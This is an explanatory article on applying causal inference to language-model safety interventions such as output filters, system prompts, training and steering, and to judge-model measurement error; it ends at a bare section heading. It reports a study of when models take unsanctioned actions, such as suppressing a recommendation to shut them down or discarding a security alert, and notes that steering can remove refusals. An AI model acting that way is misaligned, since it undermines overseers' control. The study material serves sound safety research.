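# Identifying the causal effects of safety interventions in language models

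## Causal effects and what it takes to identify them

The causal effect of a safety component is the difference between how an AI system behaves with the component and how the same system would have behaved without it. A safety component is any part of a language model or its deployment that developers add to reduce harmful behaviour. It can be a stage of training, a system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's message), a filter on the model's outputs, or an edit to its activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text). Developers routinely compare the rate of harmful behaviour with and without such a component. The users, topics or testing method may also differ, so the comparison gives the component's effect only under certain conditions.

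Causal inference is the branch of statistics that works out those conditions. In *Causal Inference*, a textbook for health and social scientists, Hernán and Robins (2020) trace the field's notation to Neyman's 1923 work on randomised experiments and to Rubin, who extended it to non-experimental data in the 1970s. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* that the same notation suits decisions about language models, such as which data mixture or prompt template to use.

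### Potential outcomes

The following example uses a hypothetical chat service and invented figures. A language model drafts each reply, and an output filter, a separate program, replaces the draft with a refusal if it classifies the draft as harmful. The service runs the filter on some conversations but not others. Let A = 1 for a conversation with the filter on and A = 0 for one with it off, and let Y = 1 if the user receives a harmful reply and Y = 0 otherwise.

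Every conversation has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the outcome it would have if the service set the filter to on, and Y(0) the outcome it would have with the filter off. Here are both, for four invented conversations:

| Conversation | Topic | Y(0), filter off | Y(1), filter on | Y(1) − Y(0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Risky | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | Risky | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
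| 4 | Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

The filter prevents a harmful reply in conversation 1, misses the harmful draft in conversation 2 and makes no difference to the others. The average causal effect is E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E is the average over units, and its value here is −0.25. This effect is the estimand, the exact quantity an analyst wants to know. It is defined by its units (these conversations), its contrast (filter on against filter off) and its outcome (a harmful reply). An average can hide large effects on individuals. In Hernán and Robins's running example, a made-up family of twenty, a heart transplant would kill six members and save six others, so the average effect is zero even though the transplant changes the outcome for twelve people.

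No real log contains a table like the one above, because each conversation runs either with the filter or without it. Suppose the service turns the filter on only for risky topics. The log then holds Y(1) for conversations 1 and 2 and Y(0) for conversations 3 and 4, and the other four cells are blank. Half of the filtered conversations contain a harmful reply and none of the unfiltered ones do, so the difference is +0.5 and the filter looks harmful even though it prevents harm. This is a difference between two separate groups of conversations, whereas the causal effect is the difference in outcomes for the same conversations with and without the filter.

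We can fill the four blank cells with zeros and ones in sixteen ways. Depending on how we fill them, the average effect is −0.25, 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Data and assumptions identify a causal quantity when together they leave only one possible value, so the data in the log alone do not identify the average effect.

The problem may be easier to avoid with language models, because a developer can run one prompt twice, with the filter and without. Epidemiologists call this design a crossover experiment. According to Hernán and Robins, it reveals an individual effect only if the first treatment has no carry-over into the second period and neither the effect nor the untreated outcome changes with time. These conditions are much more plausible for a model with fixed weights and a cleared context than for a patient. But in a live conversation, the person's next message depends on the model's last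 reply, and the developer can't return the person to their earlier state for a second run.

A model normally picks each word partly at random, so the same model may answer a prompt safely one time and harmfully the next. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested four models on 876 harmful prompts under twenty combinations of random seed and temperature (the setting that controls how random the choice of words is). Depending on the model, responses to between 18% and 28% of the prompts changed category among refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. We can account for this randomness by giving each conversation a probability of harm under each treatment instead of a fixed 0 or 1. The average effect is then a difference between average probabilities, and the algebra below stays the same.

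### Four assumptions

Let L be what the service knows about a conversation before it sets the filter. In the example, L is the topic. The standard way to identify a causal effect from a log requires four assumptions.

Consistency connects what happened to the potential outcomes:

```
if A = a, then Y = Y(a)
```

One assumption is that a conversation that ran with the filter on had the same outcome it would have had if the service had set the filter to on. This assumption fails if "on" in the log covers something other than the "on" in the causal question, such as several versions of the filter. It can fail for "off" in the same way. *How do causal assumptions work?* (Labrecque, 2026) gives the example of hospitals that do not use a certain prenatal programme, which may all follow different standards of care.

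Exchangeability is the assumption that filtered and unfiltered conversations would have had the same outcomes on average under the same treatment. In symbols, with ⊥ for "is independent of":

```
Y(a) ⊥ A          for a = 0 and a = 1
Y(a) ⊥ A | L      the same, within each topic
```

Exchangeability concerns the outcomes the two groups would have had under the same setting. It is easily confused with Y ⊥ A, which means that the observed harm rates are equal in the two groups. If the filter works, the observed rates should differ. Exchangeability fails in the four-row example because the service filters only the conversations most likely to go wrong. It might well hold among risky conversations alone if the service filtered only some of them. Logs can't confirm exchangeability because the check would require Y(1) for conversations that ran without the filter, and those cells are blank.

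Positivity, also called common support, is the requirement that every kind of conversation in the target population has some chance of each treatment:

```
0 < P(A = 1 | L = l) < 1      for every l that occurs in the population
```

If a service filters every risky conversation, its logs contain no unfiltered risky conversations for comparison, and collecting more logs under the same policy would not add any. This violates positivity. Unlike exchangeability, positivity is at least partly checkable, because an analyst can look for groups with no filtered or no unfiltered conversations.

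No interference means that a conversation's outcome depends on its own treatment and on nobody else's:

```
Yi(a1, a2, ..., an) = Yi(ai)
```

Chat services can easily violate the assumption that treating one conversation doesn't affect outcomes in another. A user whose request the filter blocks may open a second conversation and rephrase it. If the filter is off there and the model gives a harmful reply, that reply is partly an effect of the filter in the first conversation. Assigning the filter by user, so that all of a person's conversations get the same treatment, prevents a blocked user from switching to an unfiltered conversation.

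Interference can also arise when several experiments share a training run, because one may alter the result of another. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten experiments in a single training run to save computing power, changing 1.8% of the training data. They devised a test that uses short stretches of continued training to check for such interactions before the full run, and found them negligible. Their experiments covered fairly separate topics, such as memorisation, arithmetic and watermarks. Interactions would be harder to rule out between two interventions on the same safety behaviour.

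Labrecque treats interference as a side issue of consistency and lists accurate measurement as a separate assumption. In the prenatal example, a few errors in recording which hospitals used the programme and which infants died shrink the estimated difference from its true value of −0.3 deaths per 1,000 births to −0.09.

### From potential outcomes to data

The assumptions let an analyst compute the unobservable average E[Y(a)]. The symbol Σ means a sum over all values l of L.

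```
E[Y(a)] = Σ E[Y(a) | L = l] P(L = l)             average over topics
        = Σ E[Y(a) | A = a, L = l] P(L = l)      exchangeability, positivity
        = Σ E[Y | A = a, L = l] P(L = l)         consistency
```

The top line follows from arithmetic alone, since the overall average is the average within each topic, weighted by how common the topic is. The middle line uses only conversations that received treatment a. Exchangeability permits this because those conversations are no different on average from the rest within a topic, and positivity guarantees that there are some. Consistency then lets us replace the potential outcome with the recorded one. The first line already assumes no interference, because without it "the outcome under a" is not a single quantity. Everything in the bottom line is in the log, and subtracting its value for a = 0 from its value for a = 1 gives the average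 causal effect.

Labrecque explains the simplest version, without L, by filling in a table. Hospitals with the programme lose 2.3 infants per 1,000 births and hospitals without it lose 2.6. Consistency allows the analyst to write each figure into the cell for that group under its own treatment. Exchangeability allows the analyst to copy each figure into the other group's cell, so half the table is filled in by assumption. Both columns are then full, and the difference between their averages, −0.3, is the causal effect.

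Randomisation justifies the copying. If the service flips a coin for each conversation, the result is independent of everything about the conversation, including its potential outcomes. Hernán and Robins compare potential outcomes to a person's genes. Both are in place before the coin lands, so the result cannot depend on them. Hence Y(a) ⊥ A holds without conditioning on any L, and the sum simplifies to E[Y(a)] = E[Y | A = a], the harm rate in each group. Positivity also holds because the coin can land either way.

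Suppose the service picks two of the four conversations at random to filter. Across the six possible pairs, filtered minus unfiltered harm is +0.5 for one pair, 0 for two, −0.5 for two and −1 for one. The average is −0.25, the true effect, so randomisation gives the right answer on average over possible draws. A single draw can be badly off, particularly with four conversations, but this kind of error shrinks as the number of conversations grows. Randomisation does not rule out interference, and it secures consistency only to the extent that the filter that ran is the filter the question is about.

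### Identification and estimation

An effect is identified if unlimited data would be enough to recover it. Estimation is the separate task of approximating the effect with the data at hand. A larger sample helps with estimation but not with identification.

Suppose the invented service now has 10,000 conversations, 4,000 of them on risky topics. Without the filter, 20% of risky conversations and 2% of ordinary ones contain a harmful reply, and the filter halves both rates. The overall rate would be 9.2% if no conversations were filtered and 4.6% if all were, so the true effect is −4.6 percentage points. If the service instead filters 3,000 of the risky conversations and 2,000 of the 6,000 ordinary ones, the filtered group has 320 harmful conversations out of 5,000, or 6.4%. The unfiltered group has 280 out of 5,000, or 5.6%, so the raw difference is +0.8 points.

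A 95% confidence interval around that difference runs from about −0.1 to 1.7 points, so a cautious analyst would call the result inconclusive. With a million conversations in the same proportions, the interval runs from 0.7 to 0.9. The analyst would then be almost certain that the filter increases harm, but that conclusion would be wrong and the estimate would be off by more than five points. Hernán and Robins stress that the usual interval reflects only random error, so it understates the real uncertainty more as the study grows. A biased measuring device causes the same problem. Frauen and colleagues observe that when a judge model favours long answers, judging more examples only makes the biased estimate more precise.

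### Three causal graphs

Whether exchangeability is plausible depends on what causes what, and researchers draw this as a graph. An arrow from one variable to another means a direct effect on at least one unit. A missing arrow is the stronger claim, since it rules out a direct effect on any unit at all. The graph must also include every common cause of any two variables in it, measured or not. Three patterns recur:

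```
Confounder:   A ← L → Y
Mediator:     A → M → Y
Collider:     A → C ← Y
```

A confounder is a common cause of the treatment and the outcome. In the chat service, the topic is a confounder because it affects both whether the filter is on and whether the draft is harmful. This creates an association between the filter and harmful drafts even if the filter has no effect. Comparing conversations on the same topic removes this source of association.

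A mediator is a variable through which a treatment affects an outcome. Suppose a filter's refusals discourage users from asking again, and fewer attempts lead to fewer harmful replies. The number of attempts is then a mediator. An analyst who compares only conversations with equal numbers of attempts removes this part of the filter's effect from the estimate.

A collider is a variable that two others cause. Users might complain about both needless refusals, which the filter produces, and harmful replies, making complaints a collider. This creates no association between the filter and harm across all conversations, but it does create one among conversations with a complaint. If the filter was off in one of those conversations, a needless refusal cannot explain the complaint, so a harmful reply is more likely. An evaluation restricted to complaints would therefore find the filter associated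 with less harm even if the filter prevented none.

An analyst cannot always distinguish these patterns from the data alone. In the first two graphs, as drawn, A and Y are associated overall but not once the analyst holds the middle variable fixed. Yet the treatment has an effect only in the mediator graph. To tell the two graphs apart, the analyst needs knowledge from outside the data, such as whether the service records the variable before or after it sets the filter.

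### The unit of analysis

So far, the unit (the thing that receives a treatment and has an outcome) has been a conversation. Other questions need other units. A common one is the rollout, a complete sampled run of a model on a prompt or task.

| Question | Unit | What differs between units |
|---|---|---|
| Does the filter make a harmful reply to this one prompt less likely? | Rollout | Random choice of words |
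| Does a system prompt make this model safer on a class of requests? | Prompt | Subject and wording |
| Does the filter reduce the harm that users of the service encounter? | User | Topics, habits, persistence |
| Does a training method produce safer models? | Training run | Random seed, order of the data |

Pseudoreplication is counting observations at a lower level than the question requires. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, gives the example of a simulated network, where a million data packets from one run are a million observations of a single experimental unit. The remedy is to find the level at which the experiment draws new conditions, reduce each unit at that level to one number, and compute the statistics from those numbers. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of how narrow training can produce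 broad misbehaviour, counts a prompt, its paraphrases and all the replies to them as one unit. Counting every reply separately would have inflated the effective sample size of one measurement more than a hundredfold.

For training methods the trap is worse, because rollouts are cheap and training runs are not. Suppose a developer trains R models with each of two methods and samples m rollouts from every model. If harm rates vary between runs of the same method with variance σ²run, and single rollouts vary with variance σ²roll, the difference between the two methods' average harm rates has variance

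```
2 × ( σ²run / R  +  σ²roll / (R × m) )
```

More rollouts shrink only the right-hand term. Suppose, hypothetically, that the harm rate is around 5% (so σ²roll is about 0.0475) and that runs of one method differ with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. With one run per method and 5,000 rollouts per run, the standard error of the difference between methods is 2.9 points. An analyst who treats all 10,000 rollouts as independent gets 0.4 points, and will regard a 2-point gap as overwhelming evidence that the methods differ, even though two runs of the same method could easily differ by that much. Unlimited rollouts would lower the true standard error only to 2.8 points, whereas ten runs per method with 500 rollouts each would lower it to 1.0 with the same total number of rollouts. With only one run per method, an analyst cannot estimate σ²run from the data, and so cannot correct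 the interval without evidence from elsewhere.

Real models sometimes vary this much. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models five times, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, a model complied with 73% of unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another, though some of that gap may come from random sampling of the replies. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied how often safety training fails across 150 small models. They attribute 49% of the variance to the choice of pretraining data, 32% to the particular pretraining run and 19% to the seed of the later training.

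How much results vary between training seeds depends on the outcome measured. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which concerns accuracy rather than safety, the variation in a 35-billion-parameter model's accuracy between seeds was larger than the effect of any change to data or recipe tested. The paper estimates that detecting the largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per method, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. However, the language in which the model reasoned and the length of its reasoning barely varied across the same seeds.

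Saving several checkpoints, the intermediate versions of a model during training, does not solve this problem. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats the training run as its unit and checkpoints as repeated measurements of that run. A developer who can afford only one run per method can still answer the narrower question of how the harm rate would change if the service replaced one specific model with another. Thousands of rollouts on randomly assigned prompts can answer it precisely, but they don't show whether the training method would have the same effect on the next model.

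## Interventions that are defined well enough to have an effect

The effect of an output filter is well defined because a service can run with the filter on or off. Many questions about safety are vaguer. "What is the effect of safety training?" doesn't specify what the developer would do instead, and "What is the effect of the model's honesty?" doesn't specify any action.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gives harmful replies to 6% of test prompts before any safety training. Training it on 5,000 safety examples lowers the rate to 4%, while the same number of training steps on ordinary conversations raises it to 9%. Such a rise is plausible, since Fraser and colleagues found that fine-tuning can lower safety. Safety training then reduces the rate by 2 percentage points compared with no further training, and by 5 points compared with ordinary training. A developer deciding whether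 to add a training stage needs the first comparison, while one who will run the stage anyway and is choosing its data needs the second.

### Whether a trait can be a cause

Whether honesty can be a cause is a harder question, and statisticians have argued over questions like it for decades. In 1986 Paul Holland popularised the rule "no causation without manipulation", meaning that a cause must be something that could be a treatment in an experiment. Under this rule a drug can be a cause, but a person's sex or race cannot, because nobody can assign it.

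Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, applied similar reasoning to body mass index (BMI). Studies that link obesity to mortality do not specify which interventions on BMI they are comparing. Diet and exercise, for example, might bring the same person to the same BMI but leave them with different risks of death. The potential outcome "survival if BMI were 25" then has no single value, which violates consistency.

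Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, replies that this confuses a cause with the tools for changing it. He writes do(X = x) for an ideal intervention that sets X to x and leaves everything else alone, including the processes that respond to X. The side effects of diet and exercise are therefore not effects of obesity. Similarly, the pressure in a tyre affects how bumpy the ride is, even though nobody can change the pressure without changing the tyre's volume, its temperature or the amount of gas. Pearl also argues that such effects are useful because they can carry over between populations. The effect of smoking on cancer does so because it is a stable biological fact, whereas the effect of cigarette advertising depends on how people respond to it.

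A simple model shows how an effect nobody can produce directly might still guide decisions. Pearl, in *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, takes an intervention I that affects an outcome Y only through X:

```
I → X → Y          effect of I on Y = a × b
```

Here a is the effect of the intervention I on X, and b is the effect of X on Y. With suitable scaling, b is the largest effect on Y that an intervention can have if it works only through X. If b is zero, no such intervention affects Y. The result does not cover interventions that also affect Y by another route.

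Under Holland's rule, a language model's honesty can't be a cause, but an instruction to be honest can. Hernán and Taubman's objection also applies, because a developer could raise a model's score on an honesty test from 70% to 90% with a system prompt, fine-tuning or a steering vector (a direction added to the model's activations). The three resulting models might deceive users at different rates in situations the test doesn't cover. In Pearl's view, do(honesty = h) makes sense as long as honesty is a real variable inside the model that other parts respond to.

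Language models suit Pearl's position in one respect, since researchers can overwrite any activation directly, which nobody can do with body fat. But pressure can be defined as the rate at which gas transfers momentum to a wall, regardless of how anyone changed it. Honesty in a language model has no comparable definition. Researchers infer it from test scores or from patterns in activations, and these can disagree. Pearl accepts that BMI is a coarse proxy for obesity, and an honesty score is probably a coarser proxy for honesty. For now it is safer to make claims about procedures, for example that a certain prompt, or a certain vector at a certain strength, lowered the rate of deception.

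### Several versions of one treatment

Even a named procedure usually comes in versions. Write Y(a, k) for the outcome a unit would have under treatment a, delivered as version k. The versions do not matter if

```
Y(a, k) = Y(a, k')      for every unit and all versions k, k' of treatment a
```

VanderWeele and Hernán (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, call this condition treatment variation irrelevance. Their main example is an operation performed by several surgeons of differing skill. The condition can hold for one outcome and fail for another. For example, two wordings of a refusal message might prevent the same harmful replies but annoy users to different degrees.

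Almost any treatment can be divided into versions. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* (2020) gives the example of "starting breastfeeding", which may last three months or less, be exclusive or supplemented, and involve a bottle. An analyst needs to separate only the versions that could change the outcome in question.

In the invented chat service, the filter reduced the harm rate from 9.2% to 4.6%. Suppose the "on" condition includes two releases of the filter, each running on a random half of the filtered conversations. The old release blocks 30% of harmful replies and the new one blocks 70%.

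| Filter setting | Harm rate | Effect, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 9.2% | |
| Old release everywhere | 6.4% | −2.8 |
| New release everywhere | 2.8% | −6.4 |
| Half old, half new | 4.6% | −4.6 |
| 10% old, 90% new | 3.1% | −6.1 |

An analyst can define the treatment more precisely by counting each release as a separate treatment. This requires a log of which release ran in each conversation, and enough conversations with each release to estimate its effect.

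A developer who is unsure whether versions matter can vary them deliberately and compare the results. Here the two releases differ by 3.7 points, so treatment variation irrelevance fails. If their averages were equal, the average effect would not depend on the mix of releases, but treatment variation irrelevance could still fail, because the two releases might block different conversations while blocking the same number.

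It is also possible to estimate an average over the versions:

```
E[Y(1, K(1))] − E[Y(0, K(0))]
```

K(a) is the version a unit would receive under treatment a. VanderWeele and Hernán defend averaging over these versions when the decision-maker doesn't control which one is received. A patient may choose surgery but not the surgeon, and a health system cannot send every patient to its best surgeon. The drawback is that the estimate depends on the mix of versions, so an estimate of −4.6 points for the filter is out of date once the service retires the old release.

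Averaging can also require adjustment for a variable that the analyst could otherwise ignore. Suppose the service has two regions with equal numbers of similar conversations. The north filters 80% of its conversations, all with the new release, and the south filters 20%, all with the old one. Four in five filtered conversations then have the new release, and the harm rate across all filtered conversations is 3.5%, an apparent effect of −5.7 points. If both regions filtered everything with their own releases, the effect would be −4.6 points. The analyst can recover that figure by comparing filtered and unfiltered conversations within each region and averaging the two differences. The adjustment is needed because region affects both whether the filter runs and which release it uses, even though region affects harm only through the filter. An analyst interested only in the new release could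 ignore region. Wanis, Madenci and colleagues (2019), in *The meaning of confounding adjustment in the presence of multiple versions*, make the same general point about organ transplants, that the choice of confounders depends on which versions of the treatment exist.

### How cleanly developers can set each component

This table lists safety components by how closely what the developer directly changes matches the cause being studied, from the closest match to the loosest.

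| Component | What the developer sets | What may change along with it |
|---|---|---|
| Output filter | A switch | Delay, the wording of refusals, the user's next message |
| System prompt | An exact text | Prompt length, tone, attention to other instructions |
| Training data | A set of examples | Number of training steps, style of answers, order of the data |
| Activation edit | A vector, its location and its strength | Other behaviours, fluency |
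| Latent trait | Nothing directly | Everything that the chosen method changes |

The comparison condition determines how much of the right-hand column is included in the estimate. Comparing a safety prompt with no prompt combines the effect of its content with the effect of its length. A neutral prompt of similar length removes most of the length effect. Paraphrases of the safety prompt show how much the result depends on wording, and this baseline belongs with negative controls. For training data, a closer comparison trains for the same number of steps on ordinary examples in the same style.

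Activation edits rank low on how well defined they are because the developer knows the exact numbers being added but can only infer that the vector represents a concept such as honesty. They would rank near the top if the question were only what that particular vector does.

### Twelve factors varied independently

In *Propensity Inference*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) varied 12 well-specified features of a situation at once to test their effect on "unsanctioned" behaviour, meaning actions a model takes on its own that violate norms or human intentions. They built 11 simulated environments. In one, an assistant that sorts messages for a chief executive can suppress a recommendation to discontinue the assistant. In another, a spam filter can discard a security alert about an AI system. The researchers called six of the features strategic because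 they affect whether misbehaving would serve a goal-directed agent.

| Strategic factors | Non-strategic factors |
|---|---|
| A goal stated in the system prompt | Instructions about avoiding misaligned behaviour |
| Conflict between the model's goal and the humans' goals | Instructions to act independently or consult humans |
| A threat to replace or restrict the model | Instructions on how to reason |
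| Human review of the model's actions | Amount of irrelevant material |
| Whether the unsanctioned action would work | Date of the scenario |
| Whether humans can supposedly read the model's reasoning | Name of the tag around the reasoning |

The researchers drew the value of each factor at random, independently of the others, so none of the factors confounds another. They collected 628,653 samples from 23 models, up to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and used GPT-5 to classify each one against a specific description of the behaviour. They then fitted a Bayesian logistic regression:

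```
log odds of unsanctioned behaviour = b + c1(F1) + c2(F2) + ... + c12(F12)
```

F1 to F12 are the factors, and each function c gives the contribution of a factor's value. When the researchers pooled data, they gave each pair of model and environment its own baseline b. The regression starts with broad prior guesses about b and the contributions, updates them with the data, and gives a range of uncertainty for each effect. Working with odds treats a rise from 1% to 2% as about the same size as one from 33% to 50%, because both roughly double the odds. In percentage points, the second rise is 17 times larger.

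Järviniemi and colleagues usually saw no unsanctioned behaviour in the first versions of their environments, so they modified the environments until some appeared. This creates a risk of circular analysis. If researchers adjust a scenario containing a threat until the model misbehaves, then remove the threat, they should expect less misbehaviour even if the threat had no effect, because they chose every other detail for producing misbehaviour when the threat was present. To limit this risk, Järviniemi's team tested each modification on randomly drawn combinations of factors and randomly chosen models. This protection was incomplete because they drew some values more often than others (goal conflict was present 75% of the time), so the tuning still responded more to the common combinations. They also acknowledge that environments optimised to produce misbehaviour may not represent ordinary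 use.

The largest effects came from stated goals, goal conflict, and instructions about avoiding misalignment and acting independently. In its summary of the study, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, the institute estimates that a stated goal or a goal conflict multiplied the odds of unsanctioned behaviour by roughly 1.5. When either factor clearly affected a model in a given environment, the effect was in the predicted direction 92% of the time.

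To compare the two groups of factors, the team measured how much each group improved the regression's fit, alone and when added to the other group, and averaged the two results. With invented numbers, if strategic factors improve the fit by 60 alone, non-strategic factors by 50 alone and all twelve by 100, the strategic share is (60 + (100 − 50)) / 2 = 55, or 55% of the total. The real strategic share was slightly over half on average and between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 models with enough data, with no clear trend by capability. The institute points out that a different choice of twelve factors could have given a different split.

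Randomisation identifies the effects of the specific texts that the researchers inserted, and some of these texts were more prominent than others. The researchers conveyed goal conflict through several long messages about a change in company strategy. They sometimes conveyed whether an action would work through a detail, such as a calendar entry showing that two people would meet later that day. Varying whether the action would work had small effects, which the researchers took as some evidence that the models were not strongly driven by consequences, though they add that they implemented this factor more subtly. A ranking of the factors therefore partly reflects how prominently each one appeared.

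The study also tested different versions of some interventions. Rephrasing the user's instructions made practically no difference, so treatment variation irrelevance is a reasonable approximation for that kind of rewording. But making a security alert sound theatrical had a large effect. The goal came in eight versions, such as promoting American interests or global coordination, and its effects varied in ways the team found hard to interpret. The main estimates average over all eight.

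There is only weak evidence that more capable models were more sensitive to goal conflict. Much of the apparent trend came from a single environment, in which a user asks the model to email a colleague to oppose a purchase of computer chips. Recent Claude models often asked the user for clarification instead of sending the email, and the classifier counted this as unsanctioned. When the researchers excluded the four environments with the most ambiguous outcomes, the effects of stated goals and goal conflict shrank greatly for the more capable half of the models.

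Järviniemi and colleagues hoped to use such changes to infer underlying traits. If a model interferes with its operators more when doing so can save it from shutdown, a drive for self-preservation becomes a more plausible explanation than a general habit of interfering. But the experiment directly changes only the model's situation, so any drive has to be inferred. A goal conflict might increase misbehaviour because the model pursues its own goal, because the conflict draws attention to the opportunity to misbehave, or for some other reason, and the researchers say they have no direct evidence on these questions.

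### Side effects of activation edits

Steering promises something closer to setting the trait itself. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, tested how precise it is. They applied five steering methods to three small models (Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B), aiming to suppress refusals, reduce hallucination (false or unsupported statements) or reduce bias. They then measured behaviour across 18 datasets. Effectiveness is the share of the remaining gap that steering closes, so raising accuracy from 60% to 80% scores 0.5. For side effects they used

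```
entanglement = √( average of (steered score − unsteered score)² )
```

over the datasets that steering did not target. Squaring makes improvements and deteriorations count alike.

Social behaviours, such as avoiding flattery, deteriorated most, by up to 76%. Suppressing refusals reduced performance on commonsense moral questions by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination moved political answers as much as 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another. Reasoning barely changed. The refusal experiments removed a safety behaviour, because strengthening the refusal direction makes models refuse everything. Their results are therefore better evidence about attacks on a model than about a safety component.

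Siu and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B against extrinsic hallucination, meaning claims that neither the prompt nor the training data supports. One method, which uses the main direction of variation among activations, also reduced intrinsic hallucination, meaning contradictions of the prompt. Another, which uses the average difference between contrasting examples, made intrinsic hallucination worse. The causal effect of "steering against hallucination" therefore depends on the method and is undefined unless the method is specified.

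Restricting the edit can reduce its side effects. The default setting rejected vectors that changed the model's predictions too much on ordinary prompts, and removing this check often more than doubled the side effects. Applying the edit only to prompts that resembled the target also reduced the side effects but did not eliminate them. Strong edits can also produce activations that never occur in normal use, which is a problem of common support.

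### Features of text as treatments

The same difficulty arises when steering produces the treatment, as when researchers want to know how one property of a text affects its readers. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) generate such texts by steering a model's internal features. They start with labelled examples, such as civil and uncivil comments at council meetings in California. They then use a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a large set of mostly inactive features, to find candidate features that distinguish the two groups. They strengthen one feature while the model writes and measure how strongly it is present in the resulting text, because some features hardly respond to steering and others barely change at first, then increase suddenly.

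A more civil comment may also be longer or more formal. If an experimenter assigns comments to readers at random, the difference in readers' responses is the effect of the whole comment, including its length and formality. To isolate the effect of civility, the experimenter must adjust for everything else in the text. Controlling for a good embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the text, violates positivity because the embedding also encodes whether the comment is civil. Comments with identical embeddings are therefore either all civil or all uncivil.

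Feldman and colleagues therefore remove information about the treatment from the embedding before they use it as a control. In one version of the method, they predict each of the embedding's numbers from the treatment and keep only the remainder. They prove that the error in the estimated effect is then at most

```
2 × L × δ
```

Here δ is the largest remaining difference in other content between treated and untreated texts with the same controls, and L is the most that the average outcome can change per unit of that difference. The factor of 2 is needed because the treated and untreated averages can each be wrong by L × δ. If L were 0.2 and δ were 0.1, the error could be at most 0.04. The true effect would then have to be positive if the estimate were 0.05, but an estimate of 0.03 could be entirely bias. In practice, researchers can't calculate δ because they don't observe the other content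 separately.

The method can also remove too much. If steering for civility always makes comments more formal by the same amount, the treatment predicts that shift, so the method removes it from the controls. The estimated effect of civility then includes the effect of the added formality.

Feldman and colleagues tested the approach on 607,500 generated texts with simulated outcomes and a true average effect of 5. Controlling for their adjusted embeddings gave much less biased estimates than controlling for full embeddings. However, they generated the outcomes from the adjusted embeddings, which favours their method, and no human readers took part. The simulations show that controlling for a full embedding can badly distort an estimate, but they are weaker evidence that the adjustment isolates a feature's effect on real readers.

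## Safety outcomes when the treatment also changes the measurement

Random assignment makes the treated and control conversations comparable, but harm may still be measured less accurately in one group than in the other. Most safety experiments rely on a judge, usually another language model, to label each response as harmful or harmless. A safety component may change how responses read as well as how harmful they are. If the judge then misses more harm in the treated group than in the control group, the measured harm rate can fall while the true rate stays the same.

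Let Y be the true outcome and Y* the judge's label. There are two routes by which the treatment A can affect the label:

```
A → Y → Y*        through a change in actual harm
A → Y*            directly, through a change in how the judge labels
```

A randomised experiment identifies the effect of A on Y*, which combines both routes. A developer wants the effect of A on Y.

### How a judge's errors change the harm rate

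A judge's sensitivity, Se, is the probability that it flags a harmful response. Its false-positive rate, FPR, is the probability that it flags a harmless one. (Specificity is 1 − FPR.) If the true harm rate is p, then harmful flagged responses make up p × Se of the total and harmless flagged responses make up (1 − p) × FPR. Adding them gives

```
observed rate = p·Se + (1 − p)·FPR
```

Error is non-differential if Se and FPR are the same in both arms. Subtracting the control arm (0) from the treated arm (1) then gives

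```
observed difference = (Se − FPR) × (p1 − p0)
```

Youden's J is a judge's sensitivity minus its false-positive rate (Se − FPR). It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. A judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2% has a J of 0.88. If a component cuts the true harm rate from 10% to 5% and the judge's error rates stay the same, the measured rate falls by 4.4 points instead of 5. This non-differential error shrinks the measured effect, but on average it can't create an effect or reverse its direction as long as J is positive.

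Differential error adds two terms:

```
observed difference = (Se0 − FPR0)(p1 − p0)
                      + p1 (Se1 − Se0)
                      + (1 − p1)(FPR1 − FPR0)
```

Suppose the chat service randomly assigns a new safety prompt to half of 10,000 conversations. The prompt has no effect on harm, but it makes the model add warnings and polite qualifications, and the judge often labels harmful replies as harmless when they include a warning.

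| Invented figures | Control | Treated |
|---|---|---|
| True harm rate | 10% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 2% | 2% |
| Harmful and flagged | 9.0% | 6.0% |
| Harmless and flagged | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Observed harm rate | 10.8% | 7.8% |

The prompt appears to reduce harm by 3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.9 to 4.1, so the false gain is statistically significant. When harm is rare, a change in the false-positive rate affects the observed rate more than an equal change in sensitivity, because most responses are harmless. At a harm rate of 10%, lowering sensitivity by 2 points lowers the observed rate by 0.2 points, whereas lowering the false-positive rate by 2 points lowers it by 1.8.

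Differential error can arise even if the judge doesn't know which arm a response came from and labels any given response the same way in both arms. Suppose the judge catches 95% of blatant harm and 45% of subtle harm. If 90% of the harmful responses in the control arm are blatant, the judge's sensitivity there is 90%. If the treatment turns most blatant harm into subtle harm, so that only 30% of the harmful responses in the treatment arm are blatant, sensitivity there falls to 60%.

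Researchers often defend a judge by reporting how well it agrees with human raters. In the invented experiment, the judge would agree with accurate raters on 95.7% of responses. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.75, a level researchers usually call "substantial". Yet the whole measured effect is false. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) demonstrates the same problem with a real judge, which agreed substantially with human raters but produced a highly significant and entirely spurious finding. Agreement pooled across arms does not show whether the judge's errors differ between them.

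### A clinical prompt and two judges

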